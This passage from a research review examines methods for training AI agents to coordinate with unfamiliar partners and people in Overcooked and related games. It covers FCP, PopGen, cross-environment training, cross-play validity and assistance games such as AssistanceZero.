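The search produced the greatest variety of sub-tasks but the worst teammate. Across the five populations, the rank correlation with coordination was −0.4 for variety of sub-tasks and 0.3 for range of skill, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite rankings.

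Hedayatian and colleagues attribute the result to how well an agent learns to recognise its partner. To measure this, they let the agent play half a game with one training partner and then swapped in another. An agent that has been adapting to the first partner should do worse after the swap than if that partner had stayed. The size of this drop had a rank correlation of 0.7 with coordination. The agent trained on the most varied population did better with the swap than without it, which suggests that it had learned one routine to use with everybody.

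That explanation is plausible. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt only if it can tell them apart early in the game and benefits from treating them differently. In the left-and-right example, an agent that played several rounds would need only one move to identify a partner who always goes left. It would learn nothing from watching a partner who chooses at random, even if the population entropy were high. When adapting is too difficult, a routine that works passably with everyone may score higher.

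But the evidence for this is weak. With only five populations, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The negative cost is also odd, because an agent that ignored its partner's history should have a cost near zero. Perhaps a swap sometimes frees a pair that is stuck.

A bigger problem with the experiment as a test of variety is that the quality-diversity population had by far the narrowest range of skill, because the search kept the best team it could find for each box. FCP's experiments had already shown that removing weaker partners more than halves an agent's score with a human proxy. The search also started from one trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network, so the partners it produced may have shared habits that the three counts did not record. HSP had an advantage because the test partners came from a procedure much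 like its own. The result shows that a population can have varied sub-tasks and still train a poor teammate, but not that variety was the cause.

### Partners written by language models

The most recent approach, *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, October 2026), describes variety in words. *PopGen* points out that two cooks who only carry onions can take different routes around a kitchen. Measures based on movements count those cooks as different, although they would need the same help from a teammate.

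PopGen prompts a large language model to write many descriptions of how somebody might play, then to select the best ones. The model turns each of these into a short computer program that plays the game. Another model checks recorded games to see whether the program behaves as described, and a third suggests corrections. The checks and corrections repeat until the program matches its description closely enough or reaches the limit on attempts. A new agent then trains with the finished programs, practising more with difficult partners, as in MEP.

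Teiletche and colleagues compared PopGen with FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and a population of fully trained self-play agents in Overcooked and three other cooperative games. The test partners were hand-written programs, each with a distinct style. PopGen had the highest average score in all four games, although its results overlapped with CoMeDi's in two of them, including Overcooked.

In Overcooked, the FCP population consisted mostly of partners that fetched onions. The agent trained with them rarely had to fetch any itself, so it failed with test partners who left that job to their teammate. The PopGen agent divided its work almost evenly among filling the pot, starting it, collecting soup and serving. It averaged 31 points with its least compatible test partner, compared with 11 for CoMeDi, 2 for MEP and 0 for FCP. However, PopGen's score varied widely across five training runs, with a standard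 deviation of 45 points.

The researchers also varied the number of distinct styles while keeping the amount of training fixed. With one or two styles, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. The worst scores rose sharply from three styles onwards, and adding a fourth raised the average by 34%. Measured variety and the average score both levelled off after that. Variety and coordination rose together here, unlike in the experiment by Hedayatian and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. PopGen's measure compares the wording of the descriptions, and its programs matched those descriptions in only about two-thirds of the games checked. Its test partners also differed in the same way as its training partners, by preferring different jobs.

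Four styles were enough in a small kitchen, but larger games may need many more. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, argue that researchers have concentrated on making small populations diverse and neglected population size. Their method, ScaPT, puts the whole population in one neural network. The partners share most of the network, and each has a small separate section that chooses its actions, so adding a partner makes the network only slightly larger. In a one-step game with 50 rows and 50 columns, agents trained with two partners did badly in cross-play under every method, and ScaPT's scores improved markedly as the population grew.

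PopGen's programs also take little compute to run, which avoids much of the computation required for FCP's 32 separate training runs. But its descriptions reflect a language model's predictions of how people might play. Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents only with other programs, and they acknowledge that only a study with people can show whether the agents work better with humans.

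## Does success in Overcooked show that an agent can cooperate with people?

An agent can fail with a new partner because the two follow incompatible conventions, or because the partner leads it into a situation it never encountered in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that the second problem, which they call poor state coverage, causes most of the failures in Overcooked.

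They noticed the problem when they played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could confuse an agent by leaving plates on several counters. The agent could still do every step needed to make soup, but it stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down an onion.

A guessing game shows how this kind of failure can look like a clash of conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an even-numbered bulb for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The players don't need a convention, because Bob can always tell the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained pairs by self-play, each Bob learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used, and failed with other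 Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all of them.

### Starting from situations that other agents create

To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play from varied starting states. They had the second ten play games with one another and saved every tenth state. Each of these agents then resumed training with copies of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. They repeated this cycle ten times. Different agents never trained together, so they could not learn a shared convention that way.

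The table shows average points, first with an agent's own copy and then in cross-play.

| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: cross-play | Added states: own copy | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
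| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The added states more than doubled cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit and nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. This supports the explanation that an agent benefits from variety in its training whether or not its partners resemble people, which Carroll and colleagues considered unlikely in 2019. The explanation also fits the large benefit of past checkpoints in FCP, because a clumsy partner creates many unusual situations.

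Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, but these results do not fully support that conclusion. Gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain, the two kitchens where players have to agree on which way to go round a loop. The saved states also came from games between different agents. If a game begins with two cooks halfway round the ring in the direction another agent usually takes, the learner gets some practice with that agent's convention, even though a copy of itself plays the other cook from then on. The agents' scores with their own copies also rose in these two kitchens, so part of the improvement in cross-play may come from better cooking.

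No people took part in the experiment. An agent that can cope with a plate in an odd place is a better partner for a person who wants help in the kitchen, whatever researchers call that skill. I think the results show that Overcooked is a weak test of whether agents can settle on a convention together, but a reasonable test of whether they can handle surprises.

### Partners who know different things

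In the original game both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has anything to tell the other. Gessler and colleagues built a new version in which each agent sees only two cells in every direction. The recipe changes from game to game, and often only one player can see the sign that shows it. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so an agent that ignored its partner and alternated between two recipes would average zero.

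The new kitchens come in three types, each with a simple and a harder layout:

- **Grounded Coordination:** The player who knows the recipe can pay a small cost to press a button that shows it to the other player.
- **Test-Time Protocol:** There is no button, but both players learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a set of signals as they play.
- **Demo Cook:** There is neither a button nor any feedback. The player who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

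The table gives average cross-play scores for four training methods.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Added states | Other-play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
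| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

FCP had the best score in four kitchens and the worst in the other two. In one kitchen it scored only 46 points, little more than two correct soups are worth, whereas self-play agents scored 154 there with their own copies. Adding states helped a great deal in the simple Demo Cook kitchen but not enough elsewhere, so the other kitchens require more than state coverage.

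These scores come from pairs of separately trained FCP agents, a pairing that Strouse and colleagues did not report. Such pairs may fail for the same reason as the two copiers in the repeated lever game, but that can't fully explain their failure. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, an FCP agent scored 22 points with a copy of itself, while agents trained by self-play scored 172.

Gessler and colleagues point out that an FCP agent never trains with a partner like itself, and that their population was small. They used 24 partners, three checkpoints from each of eight self-play agents, while the original study used 96. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how an FCP agent trained with a full-sized population would do with a person who knows the recipe.

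### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Another way to improve state coverage is to vary the kitchen. In Jha and colleagues' Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent trains only with copies of itself, but in a huge number of kitchens. A program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, ingredients, dishes and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. The researchers kept the five original kitchens out of training.

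The first test of the idea was a small game where two players earn points by standing on different green squares. Self-play agents learned fixed routes, such as red going up and blue going down, and failed with partners who had learned the opposite. FCP agents did better, but failed when the squares moved. CEC agents trained with the squares in random places, so no fixed route would work. On a layout they had not seen, they scored 0.931 with new partners, compared with about 0.955 for a perfect player.

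In Overcooked, CEC agents beat FCP agents in cross-play on the five original kitchens, even though only the FCP agents had trained there. In 100 new kitchens, FCP agents scored zero.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CEC scored significantly higher with them than FCP did (p < 0.001). It scored lower than E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its actions. But people rated CEC better than E3T, finding it more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC got out of people's way even when this lowered the score.

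Varied kitchens and varied partners both help, but combining them did not work at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partners to CEC, the average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which applies FCP's method across many kitchens. They trained six self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens and kept an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each. A new agent then trained with these 18 partners, also in generated kitchens. At each step it had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does next.

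In a test of CECP, again in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, including FCP, MEP and CEC, and people rated it the most adaptable. In 100 unfamiliar kitchens, FCP and the other methods that train in a single kitchen failed with new partners.

Some direct evidence also suggests that CECP agents adapt to a partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the agent is carrying an onion. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the right pot, which is closer. With a beginner, it more often walks to the top pot and completes that soup itself.

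FCP's partner population doesn't fully explain CECP's success, because removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores. The comparison with people also left out E3T, the only method that had outscored CEC in the earlier study. And the unfamiliar kitchens had the same walls as the ones CEC and CECP trained in, so they were not entirely new to those agents. Still, FCP seems to have failed in the unfamiliar kitchens because it was trained in only one kitchen, which the method doesn't require.

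### High scores without much teamwork

Even a high score with real people may not reflect much cooperation. In Counter Circuit, one player can make soup alone while the other does the same or stands idle. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted how often one player's action enabled a useful action by the other. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and cooks it, that counts as one constructive hand-off. It doesn't count if the onion just goes back and forth or never ends up in a finished soup.

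The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four kinds of agent. In Forced Coordination, where neither player can finish a soup alone, the score correlated strongly with the number of constructive hand-offs (r = 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the correlation was only 0.19. The table shows the averages for Counter Circuit. COLE is another method that trains an agent with a population of partners.

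| Agent | Score with people | Constructive hand-offs | People's openings left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% |

FCP's score was low too, so it is not an example of a high score without cooperation. In Forced Coordination, it left only 37% of people's openings unanswered, about the same as the other agents.

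An "opening" here is any action that could lead to a hand-off, such as leaving an onion on a counter. Some people may have put an onion down without meaning to pass it, so the percentages probably overstate how often agents ignored an invitation. The measure also leaves out staying out of a partner's way and using a different pot, which can both be good teamwork.

A test with a scripted partner avoids the first problem. Biswas and colleagues wrote a program that placed onions on the counter for its teammate to collect. The FCP agent never took one, and the team scored zero. Perhaps few of FCP's training partners had learned to pass onions, so the agent had little reason to learn that an onion on the counter might be there for it to collect.

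In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents with an added bonus for constructive hand-offs. Hand-offs increased and task scores stayed about the same. The researchers did not test these agents with people, who might find needless hand-offs annoying.

### Is cross-play a good substitute for people?

Because studies with people are expensive, researchers often rely on cross-play, in which separately trained agents play together. Strictly, zero-shot coordination requires agents from separate teams, but usually one team runs the same code with different random seeds.

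In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shortcut is misleading. They made 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the type of memory and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. After discarding 11 versions whose agents played badly with copies of themselves, they compared pairs of agents from the same version with pairs from different versions. The average scores were almost identical, at 4.89 and 4.85.

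This is reassuring, but it covers one method in one game, Yokai, and the same team wrote all the versions. It also doesn't show whether cross-play predicts success with people. The self-play agent in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi trial did well in cross-play but badly with people.

Cross-play can overrate or underrate how well an agent would cooperate with people. Jha and colleagues note that every training run might learn the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Those agents would do well together but badly with a person who walked the other way, so the researchers also paired agents trained with different methods. Cross-play may underrate agents that have learned to follow, as the lever game suggests. Gessler and colleagues argue that agents which fail in cross-play are unlikely to succeed with people, which is reasonable for agents with rigid conventions but less so for FCP agents.

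### When the agent doesn't know what the person wants

In all these versions of Overcooked, both players get points for the same soups, and the agent trains on those points. Outside a game, an assistant often has to find out what the person wants. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP needs a known, fixed reward, and that its agents learn one task and don't infer human preferences in general. If the reward poorly matches how people approach the task, FCP may produce poor partners. The agent in Yu and colleagues' study that spoiled tomato soups with onions is a small example.

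An assistance game includes this uncertainty in the problem itself. A person and an assistant share a reward, but it depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. With π for the agent's policy and J for average reward, as before, the two objectives are:

- FCP: maximise the average of J(π, p) over a population of partners p, with the same known reward for all of them.
- Assistance game: maximise the average of J(π, h; θ) over possible goals θ, where h is the policy of a person who knows θ.

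The assistant has to infer the goal from the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies this with a block-building task in which the robot updates its estimate of the target shape after each human move. How much a move reveals about the shape depends on how the person chooses moves.

For example, suppose shapes A and B are equally likely, and a person places the first block on the left 80% of the time when building A and 40% of the time when building B. After seeing a block on the left, the robot should assign A a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If the person is instead trying to make the goal obvious, and the two figures are 90% and 10%, the same move makes A 90% likely. A robot with the wrong model of the person will therefore misjudge how likely A is.

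*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but it can't see the person's plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Each correct change to the blocks earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts the finished house, and another predicts the person's next action. During training, AssistanceZero uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and learns from the moves that turn out best.

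Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions that players needed. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

Unlike FCP, this approach used a small amount of human data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined planning with a model trained to imitate their play. They also tried simulated people trained only by reinforcement learning, as FCP's partners are. The simulated people finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and predicted people's actions poorly. FCP's weaker checkpoints might be closer to human speed, but an agent could not learn from them how a person's actions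 depend on a private goal.

Assistance games also have limits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a version that the same pair plays repeatedly. They found efficient algorithms that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would earn, and proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The guarantee holds only if the human follows a particular learning algorithm, which real people may not do.

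An agent can learn what a person wants without doing what is good for that person or for others. Strouse and colleagues say that FCP does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare, and that a partner may want to do harm. They suggest using human preference data to adjust agents and filter out bad ones before release. This would require some of the human data that FCP avoids, and developers would still have to decide whose preferences count when people disagree.

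FCP addresses one part of cooperation, working with a stranger who shares the agent's goal. Its training gives an agent no practice in bargaining or in deciding whom to trust, because two players with the same reward have nothing to bargain over and no reason to deceive each other. For a wider view of the field, Strouse and colleagues refer readers to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 review by Allan Dafoe and others, including the FCP co-authors Edward Hughes and Kevin McKee.
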